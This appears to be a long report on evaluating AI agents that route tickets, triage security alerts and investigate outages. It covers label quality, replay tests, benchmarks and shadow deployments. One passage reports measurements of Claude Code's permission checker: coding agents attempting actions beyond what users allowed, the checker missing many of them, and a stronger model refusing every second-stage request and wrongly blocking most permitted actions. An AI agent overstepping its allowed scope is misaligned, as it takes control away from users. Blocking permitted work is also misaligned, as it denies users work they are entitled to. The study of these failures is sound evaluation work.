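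But many reassignments follow a reasonable first choice. In *Scouts*, Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) examined 200 rerouted incidents at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In 122 of them, engineers had involved at least one team whose component was a reasonable suspect but was not the cause. In 28 incidents the customer was at fault, so no internal team was the right choice.

The absence of a reassignment is also weak evidence that the agent assigned a ticket correctly. In the stolen-password case, Accounts passed the ticket to Security at 11:10, and that reassignment would flag the agent's mistake. If Accounts had only reset the password and closed the ticket, the assignment would look correct in the record.

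Gao and colleagues used a slightly better label, the team that owned the incident when it was resolved. They built a "Scout", a model that predicts whether Azure's physical network team is responsible for an incident. On nine months of incidents, its precision was 97.5% and its recall 97.7%, compared with 87.2% and 91.9% for the routing then in use. They later studied the Scout's mistakes in production and found that some labels were wrong, often because engineers had not formally transferred the incident to the team that found the cause. Retraining gave extra weight to the Scout's past mistakes, so a wrong label could reinforce a wrong prediction. The right team was often clear from the incident's text, which suggests that a reviewer could correct many of these labels with little effort.

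Dropping every reassigned case would make the set cleaner but too easy. Chen and colleagues tested six existing bug-assignment methods on incident reports from ten services. The methods assigned 32–71% of all reports to the right team, but only 17–52% of those that people had first sent to the wrong team.

### What "resolved" means on a support ticket

Support software often marks a ticket as resolved because the customer stopped replying. Intercom counts a resolution by its support agent, Fin, as "confirmed" when the customer says the answer helped, and as "assumed" when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Fin's reporting guide adds that a reply such as "No" rules out an assumed resolution. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 200 say the answer helped, 500 stop replying and 300 ask for a person. The resolution rate is 70%, but only 20% of customers said they were helped. The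 500 who stopped replying could include people who gave up or phoned instead.

Other vendors add a waiting period. SparrowDesk waits 24 hours for a follow-up question, while Zendesk waits for 72 hours without activity and also has an AI check whether its bot's response was relevant. For agents that answer tickets, Zendesk uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the request was resolved. This is stricter than treating silence as a resolution, but the model can't detect a continuing problem, such as a printer that still doesn't work, if the customer doesn't report it.

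Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* distinguishes "contained" from "verified" resolutions. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions but counts both kinds in the headline rate, and it warns customers that their rate may rise as a result. A team comparing this year's rate with last year's could mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the agent.

A waiting period can also end before anyone has looked at the ticket. One customer wrote on Zendesk's support site that in a trial of about 100 tickets, roughly 30% were not really resolved automatically. In the customer's example, staff answered on Monday morning, after the 72 hours had passed. According to a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Fin gets the credit even when an employee replies to the customer afterwards. These are single complaints, so they are weak evidence of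 how common the problem is, but a team can check its own records for both patterns.

Internal helpdesks have a similar problem with "deflection", the share of requests that never reach a person. According to ITSM.tools' *Agentic AI in ITSM*, vendors use the word for three different things: the AI sent any reply, the user opened no new ticket within 24 hours, or the AI fully resolved the request and the user did not return within 72 hours. The article also says, without giving a source, that true rates are usually 15–25% below the dashboard figure.

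Later events are best used only to identify failures. A reopened ticket, a returning customer, a rolled-back change or a confirmed attack is good evidence that something went wrong, though engineers sometimes roll back a harmless change as a precaution. If no such event occurs, the case remains unproven, and someone should check a sample of these cases, for example by asking customers whether the problem went away. How long to wait before labelling a case depends on the work. A week may be long enough for a password request, but an intruder can go unnoticed for months, so "harmless" is a less certain label for last week's alerts than for last year's.

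### Seeded cases

The team knows the right answer for each seeded case because it created the case. If it stages 20 attacks and the agent escalates the alerts from 18 of them, recall on staged attacks is 90%, and nobody has to search the closed alerts for the other two. Seeded cases can't give a realistic estimate of precision, because the team decides how many attacks there are.

Staged cases also tend to be easier to classify than real ones. Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on a public dataset from the Austrian Institute of Technology, which had staged attacks on eight test networks. AACT reached 99.5% precision and 91.0% recall, both far higher than on Sophos's own alerts. Even a crude rule, based only on how often each type of alert had recently been malicious, reached 96.7% precision and 87.6% recall. Turcotte and colleagues attribute these high scores to the staged alerts being less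 noisy and less varied than real ones. The labels also contained errors. Harmless alerts occur during staged attacks too, and some events outside the attack periods were mistakenly labelled as attacks.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

Google sorts the labels it uses to test its outage agents into three grades of trustworthiness. Programs produce Bronze labels using rules of thumb. Programs also produce Silver labels, but Google calibrates these against expert-checked labels and requires a minimum quality. Human experts verify Gold labels.

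Google distinguishes an agent's "observed precision", measured against imperfect labels, from its "true precision". Suppose an agent proposes 100 fixes and Bronze labels mark 80 as correct. Experts then find that 3 of those 80 were wrong and that 12 of the 20 rejected fixes were right. Observed precision is 80%, but true precision is 89%. Experts can't check everything, so Google uses stratified sampling, dividing the incidents into groups and drawing some from each. This gives the experts a varied set, whereas a simple random sample might contain mostly the most common kind of incident.

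Google's way of collecting Gold labels can produce unreliable labels. When an engineer declares an outage under control, software suggests a structured description of the fix, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects it. This saves tedious work, but someone who has just spent hours on an outage may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it, and people tend to be swayed by an answer they have already seen. If the software and the agent misread the same log in the same way and the engineer accepts the suggestion, the mistake becomes a Gold label, and the agent's matching answer is counted as correct. An accepted suggestion also records only what the engineers did, which may not have been the best fix.

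A team can measure the problem by asking engineers to describe the fix for a random sample of outages before they see any suggestion. If their descriptions differ from the suggestions much more often than engineers normally edit or reject suggestions, the accepted labels are not reliable enough to be called Gold.

### How to run an expert review

A review that avoids these problems could go as follows:

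1. The team writes a guide that defines each label, lists the acceptable actions and time limits, and works through some borderline cases.
2. Two experts label each case separately. They see neither the agent's answer nor each other's, and they judge whether the decision was sound before they learn how the case turned out.
3. Either expert may answer "cannot tell".
4. A third expert settles the disagreements. The team keeps the first two verdicts, because it needs them to measure agreement.
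5. If a disagreement comes from a gap in the guide, the team fills the gap and relabels every case it affects.

"Cannot tell" needs to remain a separate label. Wei and colleagues allow the label "undetermined" for alerts with insufficient evidence, but they group these alerts with those that need no action. An agent that closes one is therefore scored as correct, although nobody knows whether the alert needed action.

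Dropping these cases can overstate precision just as much. Suppose experts review 500 closures and find 490 harmless alerts, 2 attacks and 8 cases they cannot decide. Without the 8, closure precision is 490 / 492, or 99.6%. If all 8 were attacks, it would be 98%, no better than closing alerts at random in the running example. The team should report the range from 98% to 99.6% and find out whether better logs would have settled the 8 cases.

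### How much two reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers label 200 alerts, chosen so that about a fifth are attacks:

| | Reviewer B: attack | Reviewer B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: attack | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer A: harmless | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

They agree on 184 alerts, or 92%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both reviewers call most alerts harmless. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

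κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer A labels 20% of the alerts as attacks and Reviewer B labels 18%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both label 3.6% of alerts as attacks (0.20 × 0.18) and 65.6% as harmless (0.80 × 0.82), so chance agreement is 69.2%. Their observed agreement is 92%, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.74. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For comparison, Ndichu and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.82 for deciding from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in their survey.

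Kappa is most useful when attacks are rare. If one reviewer finds attacks in 2% of alerts and the other marks everything harmless without looking, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is zero.

The table also shows why a score against a single reviewer is hard to interpret. If Reviewer A's labels were the reference and Reviewer B were the agent, B would have a precision of 30 / 36, or 83%, and a recall of 30 / 40, or 75%. An agent with similar scores may be as good as a second expert. An agent that scores 95% may be better than B or may just have learned A's habits, and we can't tell which from these labels. Adjudication by a third expert helps, but that expert can also be wrong, especially when there is little evidence.

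Even a small rate of reviewer error can badly distort the figures for a rare event. Suppose reviewers checked every alert in the running example, recognised all 200 attacks, and mislabelled 0.5% of the harmless alerts as attacks. Among the agent's closures, they would find the 20 real misses and about 47 false ones. Closure precision would appear to be 99.3% instead of 99.8%, and the miss rate 27% instead of 10%. The team can correct for such errors if it knows how common they are, but it is quicker to have a second expert recheck every apparent miss.

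### Choosing cases and holding some back

A random sample of 500 alerts from the running example's queue would contain about 10 attacks, and the agent would have missed about one of them. A team that wants to study misses therefore has to sample each action class and each period separately, taking a larger share of the rare kinds. It should record each case's chance of selection so that it can later calculate figures for the whole queue.

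Drawing cases from many different days also helps prevent a burst of alerts on one day from filling the sample with near-copies. Sophos had days when a misconfigured rule or a failure to remove duplicates caused such a burst. Microsoft limits repetition by keeping at most 1,000 incidents with the same grade and the same combination of detectors.

The team then divides the cases into a development set and a final test set, which holds the most recent cases. Turcotte and colleagues always test on later alerts than they train on, because a random split would let the model learn from attacks that happened after the alerts it is tested on. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend splitting by date, for example using the first 70% of cases for development and the last 30% for testing. GUIDE's published split balances grades, organisations and detectors but does not separate cases by date. It keeps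 all the alerts from one incident on the same side. Every team should do this, because otherwise the agent could be tested on an attack it has already seen.

A random split can hide a model's errors on new kinds of incident. Gao and colleagues measured Scouts' 97.5% precision and 97.7% recall on incidents they had split at random. When they tested on later incidents and retrained the model every ten days, its F1 stayed above 0.9, but it at first consistently misjudged a new kind of incident that kept recurring in October and November. A random split would have put examples of that kind in both the training and test sets, so the test would have missed those early errors. Scouts ran in production for two years, with a few weeks when accuracy fell as low as 50%.

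An agent built on a language model may need no training on the team's cases, but people still adjust it to those cases by reading its failures, rewriting its instructions and adding examples. Any case used this way belongs to the development set from then on. The team should not look at the final test set until the agent is ready, and should keep those cases out of any collection of past tickets that the agent can search. If the agent fails the final test and the team uses those failures to improve it, the next test needs new cases.

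### Removing information that came later

The reference label can use everything learned since the decision, but the agent should see only what existed when it had to act. The stolen-password ticket now lists Security as its owner and contains a note about the stolen password. An agent that reads the full record will route the ticket correctly, but this does not show how it would have done at 9:00, when it had only the employee's message and the logs up to that minute.

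Ticket text is a common source of such leaks, because people keep adding to it. Gao and colleagues note that customers often leave out necessary information, which the first few teams to investigate find and add to the description. For these incidents, the Scout saved more time in reaching the right team when it ran after those first teams had investigated. A test that uses the final text gives the agent this added information, which it won't have when it is the first to read the ticket.

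A single field can also leak the answer. GUIDE's "LastVerdict" column holds the final verdict of threat analysis. If that verdict came after the alert, the column gives a model part of the answer, so it would be safer to leave it out. GUIDE's timestamps contain deliberate noise to protect privacy, which makes it harder to tell what came first.

The history that an agent consults needs a cut-off too. AACT counts only analyst decisions made before the new alert. The Austrian dataset contained no analyst decisions, so Turcotte and colleagues treated each label as if it had arrived 1 to 16 minutes after the alert. Without that delay, the model would have had access to verdicts before anyone could have reached them. Microsoft's system looks up similar incidents from the previous 180 days. If an agent has a tool like this during a test, the search has to be limited to incidents from before the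 alert arrived, or it may return the test case itself along with its grade.

Outside services are harder to restore to their state at the time of an alert. An internet address that looked clean in March may be on blocklists by June, so looking it up in June will make the March alert easy to classify. The team can avoid this in future cases by saving the result of each lookup at the time of the original decision. For older cases it can block the lookup, although the agent may then score worse than it would have in March.

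## Testing the agent on recorded cases

Once a team has labelled cases, it can run the agent on them to see what it would have done, which is called replay. Replay is safe because a wrong answer harms nobody, and it lets the team test two versions of an agent on the same cases. But it can make an agent look much better than it is. In one published test, a lookup on two rule numbers would have outscored every agent.

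### How a replay works

A replay of the stolen-password ticket would go as follows:

1. The team restores the records as they stood at 9:00, including the employee's message, the account's status and the sign-in log up to that minute.
2. It hides the reference label, the ticket's final owner and the later note about the password.
3. The agent receives only the message. It can search the restored records with the tools it would have in live work, and software logs every search and result.
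4. The agent's assignment goes into a file instead of to the helpdesk, and a program compares it with the acceptable answers on the scoring sheet.
5. The team runs the same ticket several more times.

The third step matters because the agent misrouted this ticket after failing to open the sign-in log. If the test had given it the log, the agent would probably have chosen Security, and the team would have missed the mistake.

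Scoring should count cases where the agent gives no answer separately. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested permission checkers, which are models that approve or block the actions a coding agent wants to take, including the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With its usual model, Claude Code's checker let through 10 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. With a stronger model, it let through only one. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and it seemed to be a better judge only because Claude Code treats a refusal as a decision to block. With the stronger model, the checker also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23 with the usual model.

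The same 24 actions show why the fifth step is needed. With its usual model, the checker missed 13 of them in the first run and 10 and 16 in later runs, so a single run could have given a miss rate anywhere from 42% to 67%.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose the agent in the running example is tested five times on its 200 attacks and misses 20 each time. If it always misses the same 20, the team can look for what those attacks have in common. If it misses 100 different attacks once each, the errors are closer to random. Running the agent twice on every alert, and escalating the alert if either run flags it, would then catch most of those attacks but raise more false alarms.

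One common summary of repeated runs, pass@k, counts a case as passed if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 99.97%, but it gets all five attempts right only 33% of the time. An agent that acts alone gets one attempt, so the average success rate over all runs is the better guide to how it will perform.

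Recorded cases can't react to what the agent does. If the agent restarts a server during a replay, the recorded memory use doesn't change. Replay therefore works well for closing alerts and routing tickets, where one decision settles the case. For outages, it can test the agent's diagnosis and first proposed fix, but it can't show whether the fix would have worked.

A replay that starts from alerts also leaves out attacks that never triggered one. In Canale's simulation, the detectors caught 53% of attacks. After a language model closed some of the alerts, 30–37% of attacks still had an alert in the analysts' queue. A replay would measure the attacks lost when the model closed alerts, but not the larger share that the detectors missed.

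### Datadog's replay platform

Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems, and its agent, Bits, investigates outages. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes an early change that added the name of the affected service to the information Bits started with. The change looked harmless and worked in a handful of test cases, but in other investigations it brought in a lot of irrelevant data, which confused the agent's reasoning. No test failed, and Datadog's staff noticed the problem only when they began to see widespread misses in their own use of Bits.

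Datadog had also tried testing each of the agent's tools separately, which could not catch mistakes in how the agent combined their results. In *How we built an AI SRE agent*, Shan and Ratchford describe an early version of Bits that made 12 tool calls to find out why a message queue was running late. One call found the cause, but others returned alarming errors from another service, and the agent's summary gave the wrong cause, even though every tool could have passed its own test. Datadog also tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems kept changing and the data expired.

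Datadog then built a platform where each case contains a root cause, which the agent never sees, and a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. According to Shan and Ratchford, a language model (the judge model) scores the agent's conclusion on several criteria. Datadog aligns these scores with human judgments to decide on a pass or a fail.

The first snapshots held only data connected to the cause, and Bits did better on them than in real investigations. Barton compares this to "an open-book exam with only the relevant pages". Datadog then widened the snapshots to include components that were unrelated to the failure but belonged to the same team or platform, or had similar names. Much of the old data had expired, so the engineers discarded many cases and built new ones. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%. Barton says the tests then predicted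 how Bits behaves in production, but gives no production figures for comparison.

Datadog's current way of labeling cases is more questionable. When a customer comments on an investigation, Bits itself drafts the root cause from the comment and the recorded data. People used to review every draft, but as Datadog's confidence has grown, it has come to flag only drafts that score below a threshold for review. The time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in one week. But as with Google's suggested fixes, the agent's own mistake can become the label. The customer's comment is some protection, and Datadog says it compared the drafts with human judgments, though Barton gives no agreement rate. A team that copies this method should keep some cases that the agent didn't help label.

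Datadog runs the whole set every week and stores the score of every case. This caught a second regression, caused by a new way of reasoning about tools. The new method had done very well on a small subset of the cases. Scores for individual cases are useful even when the total stays the same. If two versions of an agent each pass 400 of 500 cases, the new one may fail 40 cases that the old one passed, and those 40 could all be database outages.

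### Five agent designs and 1,247 alerts

The most detailed published replay of alert triage is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October 2026. They fed recorded logs from one of the Austrian Institute of Technology's staged attacks, in their original order, into a working system for storing and searching security logs. The agent starts with a single alert. It can search for related activity in four ways and look up which computer an alert came from, and it must then escalate or close the alert. The test has 1,247 alerts from four days, of which 225 belong to the attack.

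Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs once on every alert, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct uses the result of each search to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine reviews and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification writes itself checking questions and answers them before revising its decision.

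The simplest design, Direct-Prompt, did best. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and had an F1 of 0.744. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% and had an F1 of 0.371, although it used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Agents did worse when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong.

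Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. The agents treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, but a search can also return nothing because the agent chose the wrong time window or looked up the wrong address.

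Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records, and 937 of those alerts (81.6%) were harmless. In the whole test, 82.0% of alerts were harmless, so closing an alert without retrieving any records was no more reliable than closing one at random. Someone reading the logs could still think the habit was sensible, because it was right about four times out of five.

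The empty searches may not have caused all these misses, because some attacks may both leave fewer records and be harder to recognise for other reasons. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both designs found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. The two did about equally well when they had records, but ReAct much more often found none.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design, AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. If a search returns nothing, AIDA treats that as a gap in the evidence that it needs to fill. AIDA made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the standard designs made about the same number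 before either decision. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), and its F1 was 0.958.

The debate between agents may not explain AIDA's lead. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for all three agents together, and both setups caught the same share of attacks. The difference in F1 could be due to chance, and the full design used more than five times as much text. The instructions may matter more. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, so if the standard designs had no similar tuning, some of AIDA's lead comes from that.

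### What a simple lookup would have scored

Tsegai and colleagues list the detection rule behind each alert. One rule fires when a web server rejects a malformed request, and another when the same source sends several such requests. The first raised 187 of the alerts and the second raised 33, and every one of these 220 alerts belonged to the attack. A script that escalated alerts from these two rules and closed everything else would therefore catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. The paper does not test such a script, but its results follow by arithmetic from the published counts, as do most of the false-alarm counts in this table:

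| Method | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 225 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 1,022 | 0.306 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 | 0.958 |
| Lookup on two rules | 5 (2.2%) | 0 | 0.989 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the script's writer has to know which rules to pick. But 170 labelled alerts from the same four days would probably be enough to find them. The script would also be useless in most live queues, where harmless programs send malformed requests too. This is more a flaw in the test than in the script, because a high score can't show that an agent has learned to investigate if the rule number is nearly enough to classify an alert. AIDA's 3.1% may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do where the same rule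 fires for both attacks and harmless activity.

AIDA's overall recall of 96.9% also hides its results on the rarer parts of the attack. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which the intruder looks for hidden pages and weak points on a website. AIDA caught 217 of those 220 alerts. It caught only one of the other five, missing all three from a scan for network services and one of the two from privilege escalation, in which the intruder gains an administrator's powers. Five alerts are far too few for a reliable rate, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge, and three of AIDA's seven misses were log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number. Still, an intruder with administrator's powers is a much more serious problem than one who is still scanning, and the overall recall does not show that AIDA missed one of the two privilege escalation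 alerts.

All 225 alerts also came from a single staged intrusion. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so it caught the intrusion if detections are counted by attack instead of by alert.

A second staged attack, on another network, provides somewhat better evidence for AIDA. The attack included stolen passwords, remote commands and data theft, and accounted for only 20 of the 337 alerts. With the same instructions as before, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. For the one it missed, AIDA searched the logs for a web address but found only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to close it.

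Language models did even worse in another test on data from the same institute. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) sorted about 1.6 million alerts into 47,064 groups by computer, type of alert and five-minute period. Several models then ranked the groups, and Mayoral-Vilches assumed that analysts had time to review the top quarter. A small model built for security work placed between 4.8% and 6.0% of the 1,621 groups that belonged to attacks in that quarter, depending on how it produced its answers. Other models, some of them much larger, placed between 5.7% and 8.1% there. Ranking the groups by the number of alerts alone placed 42.4% there.

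Choosing groups at random would have kept about a quarter, so the models did much worse than chance. They saw only the type of each alert and a rough count, and could not look anything up, so this result doesn't apply to agents that investigate. The count probably did well because staged attacks involve a lot of scanning, which sets off many alerts. A patient intruder who sets off three alerts would rank near the bottom by count.

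A team should therefore run a few simple methods on its own cases before concluding that an agent is useful. Closing every case or escalating every case takes no work. A lookup that gives each detection rule its most common verdict in the development set takes an afternoon, as does ranking by count. If the agent can't clearly beat these methods, either it adds little or the cases are too easy. Reading some of the cases will usually show which.

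The team should also report recall separately for each severity level, because an agent could miss every rare, serious attack with little effect on overall recall.

### From a balanced test to a live queue

Attacks are much more common in most tests than in live work, because test makers want enough of them to measure recall. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SIABENCH with 135 alerts for triage. They took 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms from one public dataset, and 5 attacks and 30 false alarms from another. Each case pairs an alert with a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic, and the agent has to decide whether the alert signals a real attack. Because the agent receives the right recording, it doesn't have to work out where to look, a step that often went wrong in ALERT-BENCH.

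Suppose an agent catches all 50 attacks in the balanced part of such a test and raises false alarms on 4 of the 50 harmless alerts. Its detection rate is 100%, its false-alarm rate is 8%, and its precision is 50 / 54, or 93%. In the running example's queue, where only 2% of alerts are attacks, the same rates would produce 200 correct escalations and 784 false alarms. Precision would fall to 200 / 984, or about 20%, because attacks are rarer there than in the test. Analysts who expected about one in fourteen escalations to be a false alarm would find that about four in five are.

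SIABENCH also has 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions in total, taken from sites where junior analysts train. Solutions to these exercises are available online, so Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to make it harder for a model to recall an answer. They also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training ended. The best of the 11 models answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. In the seven investigations of computer memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 87% of the answers right in the easy ones and 33% in the hard ones, and fully solved three.

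Detection and false-alarm rates also depend on which cases a test contains. Published miss rates for Claude Code's permission checker range from 5.7% to 81%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 17% for 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% for 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 11% for 1,053 dangerous commands that the company had also shown to human approvers, and 7% for a set of synthetic attacks. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the rate on real traffic. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang and colleagues found 54% in their first run. Anthropic changed the checker between some of these tests, so the choice of cases doesn't explain the whole range.

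### Where SIR-Bench's human baseline comes from

Begimher and colleagues tried to make the cases in SIR-Bench realistic by re-enacting real incidents, starting with 129 patterns from Amazon's security records. For each pattern, software set up a cloud environment like the original and carried out the attack from a separate account, which produced fresh logs for the agent to search. A language model then varied the names, places, times and techniques to turn the 129 patterns into 794 cases. Engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15%. False alarms came from activity that only looked suspicious, such as routine administration or files that a company had made public on purpose. Because each pattern produced about six cases, the 794 cases provide less independent evidence than 794 unrelated incidents would.

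The agent's detection rate of 97.1% and rejection rate of 73.4% are averages over ten runs, which varied by 1 to 3 percentage points. Results varied much more between types of attack. The agent correctly rejected 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. If 2% of alerts were real attacks, its escalation precision would be about 10% for misconfigured systems and 3.6% for malicious files. The overall rejection rate may also be too high. Weighting the four published categories by their number of cases gives 68.6%, which would mean the agent failed to reject 100 false alarms instead of the 85 reported.

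Begimher and colleagues also checked how much the agent found out. In the real incidents, it reported 41.9% of the facts, beyond those already in the alert, that experts expected a good investigation to uncover. It therefore usually recognised an attack without finding most of what the attacker had done. That may be enough to escalate an alert, but not to choose a response.

The paper compares the agent with experienced analysts, who reportedly detect 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent detects more attacks than analysts do and rejects false alarms about as well. But Begimher and colleagues cite only "SOC operational data" for the analysts' figures. They don't say which security centres the data came from, how many alerts it covered or how anyone counted the attacks that analysts missed, a number working centres seldom know.

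The analysts did not work on SIR-Bench's cases either. Their cases may have been harder or easier than the agent's, which could explain the entire difference between 97.1% and 85–90%. A fair comparison would give analysts a random sample of the same cases, with the same records and a realistic time limit.

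## Comparing the agent with human decisions on live work

In live work, people already decide cases as they come in, so to compare an agent with them, a team only has to run it on the same cases. But the result depends heavily on whether those people see the agent's answer before they give their own. In a Microsoft trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict on a phishing email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict.

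### Shadow mode and approval mode

In shadow mode, the agent decides each live case, but software only logs the decision and hides it from the people doing the work. In approval mode, those people see the agent's proposal and accept or reject it.

The agent wrongly assigned the stolen-password ticket to Accounts. In shadow mode, someone at the helpdesk would read the employee's message and choose a team without knowing the agent's choice. If that person chose Security, the log would record a disagreement for someone to look into. In approval mode, the same person would see a proposal to assign the ticket to Accounts, with a plausible note about a locked account, and might well approve it.

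Shadow mode gives the team two independent decisions on each case, but people still have to do all the work. Approval mode can save labour from the start, and the team can see the results of approved actions because they take effect. However, the person's decision is no longer independent of the agent's.

Even independent opinions need careful handling. Suppose, as before, that analysts working alone catch 160 of the 200 attacks in the running example and raise no false alarms. Shadow mode would then produce these counts:

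| | Analyst escalates | Analyst closes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 150 (all attacks) | 350 (30 attacks) |
| Agent closes | 10 (all attacks) | 9,490 (10 attacks) |

The agent and the analysts agree on 9,640 alerts, or 96.4%. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes this kind of agreement rate as a test of readiness. In that test, people decide without seeing the AI's answer, and every disagreement counts as a case that needs a human. By that measure, the script that closes every alert unread would score higher than the agent, because it would agree with the analysts on 9,840 alerts (98.4%). The measure also penalizes the agent for the 30 attacks that only it caught.

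Sending the 360 disagreements to an expert is more useful. The expert would find 30 attacks that the analysts missed and 10 that the agent missed, and the organisation could then respond to all 40. But the expert would not see the 10 attacks that both missed, which are among the 9,490 alerts that both closed. The agent's recall would therefore appear to be 180 / 190, or about 95%, instead of 180 / 200, or 90%.

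### What products call shadow mode

Vendors don't agree on what "shadow mode" means. zofiQ's *ConnectWise Agents Testing* (2026) describes shadow mode for the company's agents, which fill in and assign tickets in ConnectWise, a helpdesk system. In this mode, the agents run on new tickets and log what they predicted, which fields they would have changed and why. They write nothing to the ticket, so the people handling it can work without seeing the prediction.

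zofiQ advises switching an agent to live mode when its predictions are "consistently correct", but gives no figure for this. It has someone judge the predictions by reading the log, where the agent's reasoning appears with each one. That reader can be swayed just as an approver can. A team would do better to compare the predictions with what the helpdesk decided, and read the reasoning only for the disagreements.

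Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* describes something closer to approval mode. The agent drafts a reply to each customer email and adds it to the ticket as a highlighted private note. The customer doesn't see the note, but the employee who replies does, and can insert, edit, ignore or rate the draft. Freshdesk suggests comparing the drafts with the replies that staff send, for a period such as two weeks. If an employee inserts a wrong draft and changes only two words, the sent reply will closely match the draft, so this comparison can make the agent look better than it is.

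GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, uses "shadow" in yet another sense, for a run that makes real changes to a safe target outside production. Such a run can reveal problems that a log of proposed actions can't, such as a missing permission or two runs creating the same record. The guide uses "staged" for a run that shows what the workflow would do, which is roughly what zofiQ calls shadow mode.

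Two of GitHub's rules are useful in any comparison. The first is to save each prediction when the agent makes it, because reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. The second is to record who or what made each correction, since an automated edit to a ticket isn't evidence that a person disagreed with the agent.

### Actions that nobody carried out

Neither shadow mode nor approval mode shows what would have followed from an action that nobody took. Suppose a service slows down and the agent would restart the server, but the engineer adds capacity instead and the service recovers. The team still doesn't know whether a restart would also have worked, or whether it would have interrupted customers' orders.

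Approval mode has the same gap for rejected proposals. It does show what happens after an approved action, but only for actions that a person thought were safe. If reviewers are good at judging this, the approved actions will turn out better than the agent's actions would without review.

As with replay, this problem matters less for closing alerts and routing tickets, because an expert can still judge a closure that never took effect. For outages, it is worse in longer episodes, because once the engineer has done something different from what the agent proposed, the agent's next step responds to a situation it didn't create.

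A test copy of the system can show that a restart command runs without errors, but without real traffic it may not show whether the restart would have ended the outage. The team eventually has to let the agent carry out some fixes under supervision, starting with those that are easy to reverse.

### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how an agent's verdicts affect the people who review them. The trial recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst was in one of three randomly assigned groups:

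- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) first saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious, then the rest. They also saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its explanation.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails ordered in the same way as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

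The queues came from a set of 93 emails, only 11 of them malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono had to create some. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation the agent had written for a real one.

Each queue contained one malicious email with a wrong verdict, one harmless email with a wrong verdict, and 23 emails with correct verdicts. Bono told the Aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time, which matched the actual rates in the queues. Analysts could earn more by being fast and accurate, and recognising a malicious email was worth four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

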